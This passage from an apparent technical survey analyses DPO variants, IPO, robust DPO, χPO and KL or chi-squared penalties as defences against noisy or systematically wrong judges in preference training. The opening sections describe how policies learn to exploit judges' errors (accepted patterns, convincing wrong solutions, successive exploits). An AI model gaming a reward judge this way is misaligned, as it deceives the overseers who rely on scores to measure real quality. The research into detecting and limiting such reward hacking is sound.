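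A pattern also has to earn more than the policy's average response. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability a, and accepts a share q of all responses to the prompt, the pattern's average advantage is:

average advantage = (a − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses on hard prompts, so pattern B, with an acceptance rate of 50%, would have an average advantage of +0.71. On easy prompts, they accepted about 64%, so its average advantage would be −0.29. Training would make the pattern rarer on those prompts, because an honest attempt would earn more reward. The size of the advantage also accounts for the one failed prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted overall, so the pattern had little advantage.

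The same comparison explains how one exploit can replace another later in training. Once pattern B fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 50%. Pattern A, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then has a large advantage whenever the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues observed such later exploits in six runs, and each time the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the original. So although exposure at the start of training predicts the first exploit, it may not predict the final one.

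The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, which could account for some of the difference between them. But the explanation fits Zhou's upper limit, under which the danger is also greatest on tasks where the policy is usually wrong.

### Patterns that nobody has listed

Developers can calculate exposure only for patterns they already know. Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 known patterns that a program could recognise, and a policy that had learned to produce them. The convincing wrong solutions in Wang's runs are harder to list, because each contains a different mistake.

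We can still do a rough version of the calculation by counting all wrong solutions as one pattern. Wang's smaller policy wrote 64 solutions per step, and nearly 80% were wrong at first. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge initially accepted 43% of wrong answers, which gives an exposure of about 21, and exploitation began at step 13. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 16%, which gives an exposure of about 8, and exploitation began at step 49. As predicted, exploitation began earlier with the higher exposure. Both exposures are far above the lowest level at which any pattern spread in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, but the settings differ too much for a closer comparison.

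Rare exploits can take much longer to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a way to study this by building known biases into a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight such biases, after between 68 and 478 steps, and took longer to find those less closely connected with the task. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment may be an extreme case, since gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. If a run shows no exploitation after a few hundred steps, the policy may just not have found the judge's less obvious errors yet.

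## How does a conservative target limit what a wrong label can do?

A conservative target is a training target set below full confidence in a label. It gives the policy a finite margin to reach on each pair, which limits how far a wrong label can move the policy. A wrong label still moves the policy in the wrong direction, and the target limits the effect of correct labels in the same way.

Most of the methods below change the DPO loss. Reward models train on nearly the same loss, so these methods can also make a reward model more conservative before reinforcement learning begins.

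### Why DPO never finishes with a label

DPO scales each pair's update by a gradient weight, sigmoid(−margin). This weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero or changes sign. If the judge wrongly preferred 398 to 408 as the product of 17 and 24, the loss for that pair is therefore lowest when the policy never answers 408.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to how DPO treats unanimous preferences. If response A has won every recorded comparison with B, the Bradley–Terry formula can match that record only with an infinite difference in scores. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability for every value of β, so DPO's KL penalty has no effect on the solution.

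Unanimous records are common because most datasets have one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous. Even with three labels per pair, if 80% of people prefer A, all three labels will favour A about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses and three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO moved towards always giving response A at every value of β they tried. Real training runs end long before a margin becomes infinite, but according to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, DPO's margins tend towards infinity and even preferred responses can lose nearly all their probability.

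Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has some accidental protection. Fitting hard labels exactly would require infinite scores there too, but developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the labels completely. Its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a simple remedy in a 2023 note. Conservative DPO assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong and trains on the pair in both orders:

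loss = (1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) + ε × L(rejected, chosen)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues, and reversing the pair changes the sign of the margin. The gradient weight becomes:

(1 − ε) × sigmoid(−margin) − ε × sigmoid(margin) = sigmoid(−margin) − ε

The weight is zero when sigmoid(−margin) equals ε, which gives the optimal margin:

margin = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

Beyond this point the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. With ε at 0.1, for example, the weight at a margin of 5 is −0.093.

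| ε | Gradient weight at the start | Optimal margin | Difference in log-probability gains at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 46 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 22 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 11 nats |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4 nats |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 nats |

The last column shows that a finite target can still allow a large change. A difference of 22 nats multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. Spread over a 200-token response, this is only about 0.1 nats per token, but it is enough to reverse almost any preference the reference model had. With β at 0.5, the same ε allows a difference of 4.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by 81.

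Conservative DPO suits labels from weak models because developers expect some of those labels to be wrong. Cui and colleagues chose it for this reason when they trained on the combined scores of several weak models.

### IPO's fixed margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. Each label enters the loss twice, once in each order. In the order the judge chose, the target margin is 1. In the reverse order, it is 0. The loss for a pair is therefore proportional to:

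(margin − 1)² + margin²

The slope is zero at a margin of 0.5, and IPO is usually written with that target directly:

loss = (margin − 0.5)²

IPO's target is the same for every pair and every β. To reach it, the two responses' log-probability gains must differ by 5 nats at β = 0.1 and by 1 nat at β = 0.5, so raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference model even when every label agrees. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the best IPO policy gives the winner a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1. The best DPO policy gives it a probability of 1 at both values of β.

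To match IPO's target margin of 0.5, conservative DPO would need an ε of 0.38, so at the same β IPO is much more cautious than conservative DPO with ε at 0.1. But IPO gives a wrong label more influence in one respect, because the pull of a squared loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target. If the policy has a margin of 3 in favour of the correct response and the label contradicts it, IPO pulls seven times as hard as it does at a margin of 0, while DPO's pull less than doubles.

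Like ordinary DPO, IPO does not determine how much probability goes to responses that no label covers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a single best policy when the data cover every response the reference model can give, but no language dataset covers them all. This may be why IPO also over-optimised in the experiments with Reddit summaries, although less than DPO did.

### Robust DPO

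Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same assumption as conservative DPO, that the judge reverses each label with probability ε. But they subtract the reversed term instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the effect of the flips on average. If A is truly better than B, the judge chooses A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the loss over both cases gives L(A, B) a coefficient of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The two terms in L(B, A) cancel, so the average equals the loss that correct labels would have produced.

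Robust DPO isn't conservative, because it gives each individual label more weight than DPO does. Its gradient weight is sigmoid(−margin) + ε/(1 − 2ε), while DPO's is sigmoid(−margin). The table compares the three weights with ε at 0.1.

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

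A wrong label therefore pushes the model harder under robust DPO than under DPO. Robust DPO relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs, so that the combined push is in the right direction. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, it also needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate ε of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### One noisy comparison under each loss

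Suppose response A is better than response B, and the judge compares them many times but gets 20% of the comparisons wrong. A then wins 80% of the time in the data.

DPO reproduces the label frequencies in the data, so its optimal preference probability for A is 0.80. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 gives the reverse of each label a weight of 0.2, which lowers the optimal probability to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Robust DPO subtracts the expected flips, so its optimal probability is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, which is the true probability.

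Let p be the share of labels that favour A. At DPO's optimum, the model's implied probability that A is preferred equals p. Conservative DPO multiplies the distance between p and 0.5 by 1 − 2ε, and robust DPO divides it by 1 − 2ε. With repeated comparisons, conservative DPO accounts for the noise twice, because disagreement among the labels has already lowered p to 0.80.

The results change when each pair has a single label and the policy can fit every pair separately. The table gives the optimal preference probability for the truly better response. For IPO, this probability is the sigmoid of the optimal margin.

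| Loss | Many labels, 80% correct | One correct label | One wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| IPO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a single wrong label, DPO and robust DPO both keep increasing the margin in favour of the wrong answer without limit, while conservative DPO and IPO stop at a finite margin. Robust DPO is more dangerous than DPO because its loss has no lower bound. With ε at 0.2, the loss for a single label is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −6.7 at a margin of 20. DPO's loss can't go below zero, and its gradient weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Robust DPO's weight never falls below 0.33, so training keeps raising the margin at a steady rate. The guarantee from Chowdhury and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the policy's parameters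 are bounded.

A real policy is somewhere between the two cases. Because it uses the same parameters for every pair, it treats similar pairs much like repeated comparisons early in training, so correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. If training continues until the policy can fit individual pairs, each wrong label starts to have its own effect.

### What happens when labels are flipped at random?

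Chowdhury and colleagues tested the three versions of DPO on a task in which GPT-2 Large, with about 800 million parameters, completed film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the reviews were, and its scores served as the gold standard. The researchers kept 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in score and reversed each label with a probability of 40%. They set the flip rate in the conservative and robust losses to this true value.

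| Training data and loss | Average gold score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, DPO | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, DPO | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, IPO | 0.82 |
| 40% flipped, robust DPO | 0.99 |

The conservative losses did worse than ordinary DPO, and the rule from the worked example suggests why. If 60% of the labels on similar pairs are correct, the optimal probability for the better response is 0.60 under DPO and 1 under robust DPO, but only 0.52 under conservative DPO. The policy has learned almost nothing when it reaches the conservative target, which is also why the target prevented large mistakes.

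The conservative loss did help when Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a reward model for PPO. The gold score was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a conservative one and 0.94 with a robust one. They report the spread across generated reviews, which doesn't show how much these averages would vary between training runs.

They also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data without flipping any labels. With ε at 0.1 and GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama-2 policy with 7 billion parameters improved its win rate over its starting point by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large.

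Ordinary losses can tolerate much random noise if the two kinds of response are easy to tell apart. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss has no gradient beyond a margin of 1. They used Anthropic's datasets of statements about an AI's own dispositions and flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points.

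On a dataset about willingness to make acausal trades, the model's internal representations of the two classes were far apart, with an average separation of 18.3, and accuracy stayed high until many of the labels had been flipped. On a dataset about the desire to remove safety precautions, the separation was 5.1, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. Accuracy on both datasets reached chance when 50% of the labels were flipped, since the labels then contain no information.

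The separation depends on the model as well as the data. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had smaller separations on both datasets and was the least robust. An instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model had the largest separations and was the most robust. A strong policy may therefore need less protection from a judge's random errors than a weak one.

In Im and Li's theory, the number of examples needed grows with the flip rate ε at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor that Chowdhury and colleagues found for robust DPO. That factor is 16 times larger at 40% flips than at 10%. Im and Li didn't test conservative or robust DPO, so their results don't show how much either would have helped on the harder dataset.

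### Losses that discount labels the student disputes

A conservative target stops the policy from becoming too confident in labels that already match its predictions. Some other losses act on labels that contradict the policy's predictions, reducing the influence of those to which it assigns very low probability.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, compared seven losses of different kinds. One was the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two sets of probabilities and can't exceed 2. Suppose a label is fully confident and the student gives the labelled answer a probability of q. The gradient weights are:

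cross-entropy: 1 − q

squared Hellinger distance: √q × (1 − q)

When q, the probability the student gives to the label, falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the cross-entropy weight rises from 0.50 to 0.99, but the Hellinger weight falls from 0.35 to 0.10. Under the Hellinger loss, a label that contradicts something the student is sure about therefore has little effect. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also makes the student's confident mistakes harder to correct.

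Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes to judge whether responses were harmless or helpful. A smaller model labelled 4,000 examples for a larger one, and the researchers then inverted 10% to 50% of those labels at random. The training losses they compared performed similarly without inversions. With 10% to 40% of labels inverted, the Hellinger distance was the most robust, sometimes beating the next best loss by as much as 3 percentage points, while cross-entropy deteriorated considerably.

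The Hellinger distance's largest reported advantage over cross-entropy was 8.6 points (59.7% accuracy against 51.1%), but this was with half the labels inverted, when the labels give no net information about the right answer. At that noise level, the Hellinger distance beat cross-entropy in only 5 of 12 combinations of dataset and models, and every loss function gave below-chance accuracy on the harmlessness data. The results with 10% to 40% of labels inverted are better evidence.

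The advantage also shrank when Yao and colleagues added the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which likewise lets a student disagree with its teacher. None of these losses helps a student that has completely fitted its teacher's labels.

### Systematic errors keep their direction

Conservative and robust DPO use the same ε for every pair. This fits a judge that makes random errors, but weak judges tend to make systematic ones. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on most pairs but 30% of the time when a long wrong answer is paired with a short correct one. The table shows the optimal preference probability for the correct answer, assuming the policy can distinguish the two kinds of pair.

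| Kind of pair | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pairs | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Long wrong answer against short correct one | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Under all three losses, the policy learns to prefer the long wrong answer. Conservative DPO weakens this preference, but it also weakens the useful preferences learned from the other pairs by the same proportion. Robust DPO strengthens the wrong preference because it attributes part of the 30% of labels that are correct to accidental flips and corrects for them.

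Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors of this kind. They simulated a judge whose mistakes depended on features of the pair, such as the length of the responses, and reversed the labels on the pairs where a mistake was most likely. They trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by a language model, and tested it on labels they hadn't reversed. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's responses to 1,000 prompts with its responses before preference training.

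| Loss | Accuracy at 0% flipped | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 40% | Win rate at 0% | Win rate at 20% | Win rate at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Learned flip rates | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

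Conservative DPO's accuracy fell almost as far as DPO's, as we would expect, because the method doesn't change the direction of the errors. Robust DPO was more accurate at 20% but worse than guessing at 40%. In the experiment with random flips at the same rate, robust DPO had matched DPO trained on correct labels.

The win rates are more favourable to conservative DPO, staying between 66% and 68% at every flip rate, perhaps because the policy changed too little for the errors it learned to affect its responses. At a 40% flip rate on another dataset, HH Golden, DPO won only 27% of comparisons with its starting point, while conservative DPO won 49%. But the benefit disappeared with larger models. At the same flip rate on UltraFeedback, both methods won 56% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B and about 35% with Mistral-7B. A conservative target sometimes limits the harm from systematic errors,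 but these results don't support relying on it.

### Estimating a separate error rate for each pair

The last row of the table is Xu and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate ε for each pair. It uses the likelihood of the observed label:

loss = −ln((1 − ε) × q + ε × (1 − q))

Here q is the policy's preference probability for the labelled response. A very small separate model predicts ε from features such as the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the current margin. The researchers update the two models in turn. If ε rises above 0.5, the gradient changes sign and training lowers q. With ε at 0.9 and q at 0.3, for example, the gradient weight is −0.25.

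Learning the flip rates can correct the direction of a systematic error, which no uniform flip rate ε below 0.5 can do. With 40% of the labels reversed, accuracy with learned flip rates was about 71% for Pythia-1B and 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52% and 65% for DPO.

The test favoured the method, however, because the simulated errors followed a simple rule based on measurable features, and the correction fitted the same kind of rule. A judge that is fooled by tidy but wrong working makes errors that depend on whether the answer is correct, which can't be inferred from its length. Without simulated errors, the method was 2.3 percentage points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the next best loss, but its win rate was no better than DPO's.

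The method also depends on the policy learning something correct before it is used to estimate which labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues first train the flip-rate model alone, using what the policy learns early in training. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, skipping this step lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%, with all other settings the same. If what the policy learned early was wrong, the method could reverse correct labels.

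Other methods use the judge's scores to vary each pair's target or weight. Reward model distillation trains the policy to match the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.9, the target margin is 1.1 rather than infinite. The first version of this work, *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), reports results similar to DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better ones on biased data. The improvement was clearest for a pessimistic version that allows for several plausible reward models. Afzali and colleagues instead multiply each pair's loss by the weak judge's confidence, which works with DPO, IPO and robust DPO.

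### Choosing ε when the error rate is unknown

A developer who has trusted labels for a small sample can use the judge's error rate on that sample as a first estimate of ε. If the judge is wrong on 40 of 200 pairs, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The developer can also check whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. If they are, a single ε is the wrong remedy.

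The rate of disagreement with human labels can be a misleading estimate of ε. The labels from Tao and Li's small teacher differed from human labels on 39.4% of pairs, and setting ε to 0.394 would limit the margin to 0.43. But those differences did little harm under ordinary DPO, and so low a limit would have restricted what the student learned from the other 60% of pairs.

The alternative is to try several values of ε and keep the one that works best on held-out labels. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for robust DPO on HH-RLHF, trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best accuracy came from 0.1, although Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of that dataset's labels are noise. The most useful ε can therefore be well below the estimated error rate.

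Held-out labels from the weak judge can guide the choice of ε if the judge's errors are random. With 20% of labels flipped at random, two policies with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 68% and 62%, so the better policy still ranks first. If the errors are systematic, the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels, as they do in early stopping, and choosing ε this way may give a value that is too low.

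β complicates the choice because it also limits movement. With one label per pair, an ε of 0.1 with β at 0.2 has the same target as an ε of 0.25 with β at 0.1, a difference of 11 nats in both cases. A developer who tunes ε without adjusting β may only be finding a better overall limit on movement, and not a better estimate of the judge's error rate.

If ε is very small, the target is so distant that a short training run may never reach it, and conservative DPO behaves like ordinary DPO. If ε is too large, the policy learns slowly and stops early, even on pairs with correct labels. At ε = 0.4, the policy's first updates are a fifth as large as they would be under DPO, and at ε = 0.5 the policy learns nothing.

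Setting ε too high is more dangerous with robust DPO than with conservative DPO. Suppose the judge gets 10% of repeated comparisons wrong, but the developer sets ε to 0.2. Conservative DPO's optimal probability for the better response is then 0.74 instead of DPO's 0.90, which is overcautious but stable. Robust DPO's formula gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.17. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit, however many labels the developer collects.

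## How far should the model be allowed to move from its starting point?

A reward model's scores are most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, which often come from the reference model. The policy's distance from the reference model is therefore a rough measure of how much to distrust the reward model's scores, and a developer can reduce the risk of over-optimisation by limiting that distance.

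The reasoning is weaker for a prompted judge, which hasn't learned from the reference model's responses and so may be as wrong about a common response as about a rare one.

### What the KL penalty permits

Training usually limits this movement with a KL penalty, maximising the average score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, called the reference. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each response its reference probability times e^(score/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses. This policy is best because the objective for any policy equals β × ln Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from this solution. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is smallest when the policy equals the solution.

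The table applies the formula to three invented responses. The judge scores the first two correctly but gives the third, which is bad and rare, a score of 4 instead of 0.

| Response | True quality | Judge's score | Reference probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1 | 1 | 90% | 75.7% | 44.2% | 0.5% |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 9.9% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 3.2% |
| Bad but overrated | 0 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 96.3% |
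| Average true quality | | | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 0.07 |

At β = 0.25, the bad response's three-point lead over the adequate one multiplies its odds by e^12, or about 163,000, which easily outweighs the initial odds of 900 to 1 against it. A large β keeps the bad response from dominating but also limits how much more likely the good response becomes, so no value of β raises the average quality above about 1.25.

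The penalty is lenient because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Always giving a one-in-a-million response incurs only twice the penalty of always giving a one-in-a-thousand response.

### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same for every penalty strength. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

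They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth in KL divergence, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

Even if a penalty can't raise the peak, it may be easier to use than early stopping. A penalised run can settle near a fixed distance from the starting model, whereas an unpenalised run keeps moving away and the developer has to stop it at the right moment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that stopping when the proxy reward levels off may be too late.

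Stopping training at the right time can work better than penalising a model for moving away from its starting point. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 policy. That policy had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one trained with a KL penalty.

Later tests of the penalty gave conflicting results. None of the penalty strengths that Liu and colleagues (2026) tried prevented exploitation of their non-reasoning judge. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the penalty had clear benefits in several settings. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with three kinds of reward. The reward-model rows show win rates against reference responses, and the others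 show accuracy on GSM8K.

| Source of reward | Policy's parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Small model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Small model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
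| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The model judge had 1.5 billion parameters and was given the correct answer. Without a KL penalty, the larger policy still learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The penalty prevented this collapse. With the rule-based check, which is harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger policy's.

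In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The penalty still helped, so in those runs it did more than this form of early stopping. But they didn't compare the policies at equal distances, which is what Gao's claim is about.

Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so the penalty limited movement since the last reset instead of since the start. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. When they plotted gold score against KL divergence from the initial model, no fixed penalty matched the resets. For one Qwen policy, though, the resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

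They explain this result by the shape of the judge's errors. An exploit may earn a high score only in a very specific form, such as an answer full of stray brackets, while true quality changes little between similar responses. A sharp peak in the judge's score therefore suggests an exploit. Training for longer between resets tends to lead the policy away from such peaks. Gradient regularisation does this directly by penalising the size of the gradient, which favours policies whose score barely changes when their parameters do. Neither method should help against broad errors, which may well include a general preference for long answers.

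A penalty can also preserve faults that training would have removed. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with a light penalty reduced the share of accepted responses that were exploits, compared with the starting model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 undid this improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mixture of good and bad accepted responses, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would produce.

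### Penalising rare responses more heavily

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance. They propose the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities instead of its logarithm. Let C be the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses:

C = average of (policy probability / reference probability)

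chi-squared divergence = (C − 1) / 2

C is 1 if the policy hasn't moved from the reference model. If the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, C is 1,000, and if the reference model gives it one time in a million, C is a million.

This ratio matters because it limits how wrong the judge can be. If ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

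average error on the policy's responses ≤ √C × ε

In the three-response example, the judge's only error is 4 points on the bad response, which has probability 0.001, so ε is √(0.001 × 16), or about 0.13. For a policy that always gives the bad response, the bound is √1,000 × ε, or 4 points, which equals the judge's error on that response.

Limiting KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Suppose a policy gives a response 1% of the time that the reference model would give once in 100 million attempts. The KL divergence is only about 0.13 nats, but C is about 10,000, so the judge's average error could be 100 times as large as on the reference model's responses.

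Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by:

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The next table shows both penalties applied to the three responses.

| β | Bad response, KL | Bad response, chi-squared | Average quality, KL | Average quality, chi-squared |
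|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.7% | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.0% | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The same β has different effects under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare their best results, which are about 1.25 with KL and 1.94 with chi-squared, out of a possible 2. If β is small enough, the model still ends up giving mostly the bad response.

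### The change to the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, applies this idea to DPO. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO uses ln z as the response's gain, while χPO uses z + ln z:

margin = β × [(z + ln z) for the preferred response − (z + ln z) for the rejected response]

The logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty, which χPO keeps because a DPO-style loss can't be derived without it. The added z corresponds to the chi-squared penalty.

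Suppose training aims for a margin of 2.2 with β at 0.1 and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged. The preferred response must then become e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times as probable under DPO, but only 20 times as probable under χPO. More generally, if true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β with χPO and by up to e^(R/β) with DPO. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,026.

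The chi-squared term limits how far χPO can raise a response's probability, but does little to limit how far χPO can lower it. When z is close to zero, the logarithm dominates, so χPO can lower the probability about as far as DPO can, even if the judge wrongly rejected a good response.

χPO also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R. Beyond that limit, a label has no further influence, whereas conservative DPO would pull the margin back. A bound on the judge's scores can help as well. In the three-response example, a developer who knew that no response deserves more than 2 could cap the scores there. The bad response would then only tie with the good one, which is 99 times as common in the reference model, and the KL penalty would keep it below 1% at every β.

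### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any target policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is now the target policy's value. The data therefore need to cover only the good responses that the developer wants the model to learn, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might produce, including bad ones. If a target's C is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

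The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the responses being compared, that the policy can represent the best solution, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward. With a weak judge, the last assumption matters most because it allows random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the judge consistently favours long answers, the "true reward" in the theorem is the judge's own preference, and the theorem guarantees only that the policy will satisfy that preference. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it is more useful for describing how errors shrink with more data than for predicting their size.

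The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

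The two methods perform almost equally at DPO's usual settings, shown in the first row. χPO does better when training continues too long or β is too small. In this experiment, it lost much less performance under badly chosen settings but hardly improved the best result.

### Planning for the lowest plausible reward

The chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism, which means optimising a low estimate of the reward where the evidence is thin. Other methods estimate the uncertainty from disagreement among several judges. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, instead describe a game. For each policy, an imaginary opponent chooses the reward function that minimises:

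η × (policy's average score − baseline's average score − β × KL divergence) + preference loss

The developer then picks the policy with the highest resulting value. The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which penalises the opponent for contradicting the labels. If no label covers a response, the opponent can give it a low score with little penalty, so a policy gains nothing by relying on that response. The baseline is a fixed set of responses, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. The number η sets the strength of the pessimism.

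Searching over every possible reward function is impractical, but the game reduces to a simple loss in three steps.

1. Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so the opponent can choose first.
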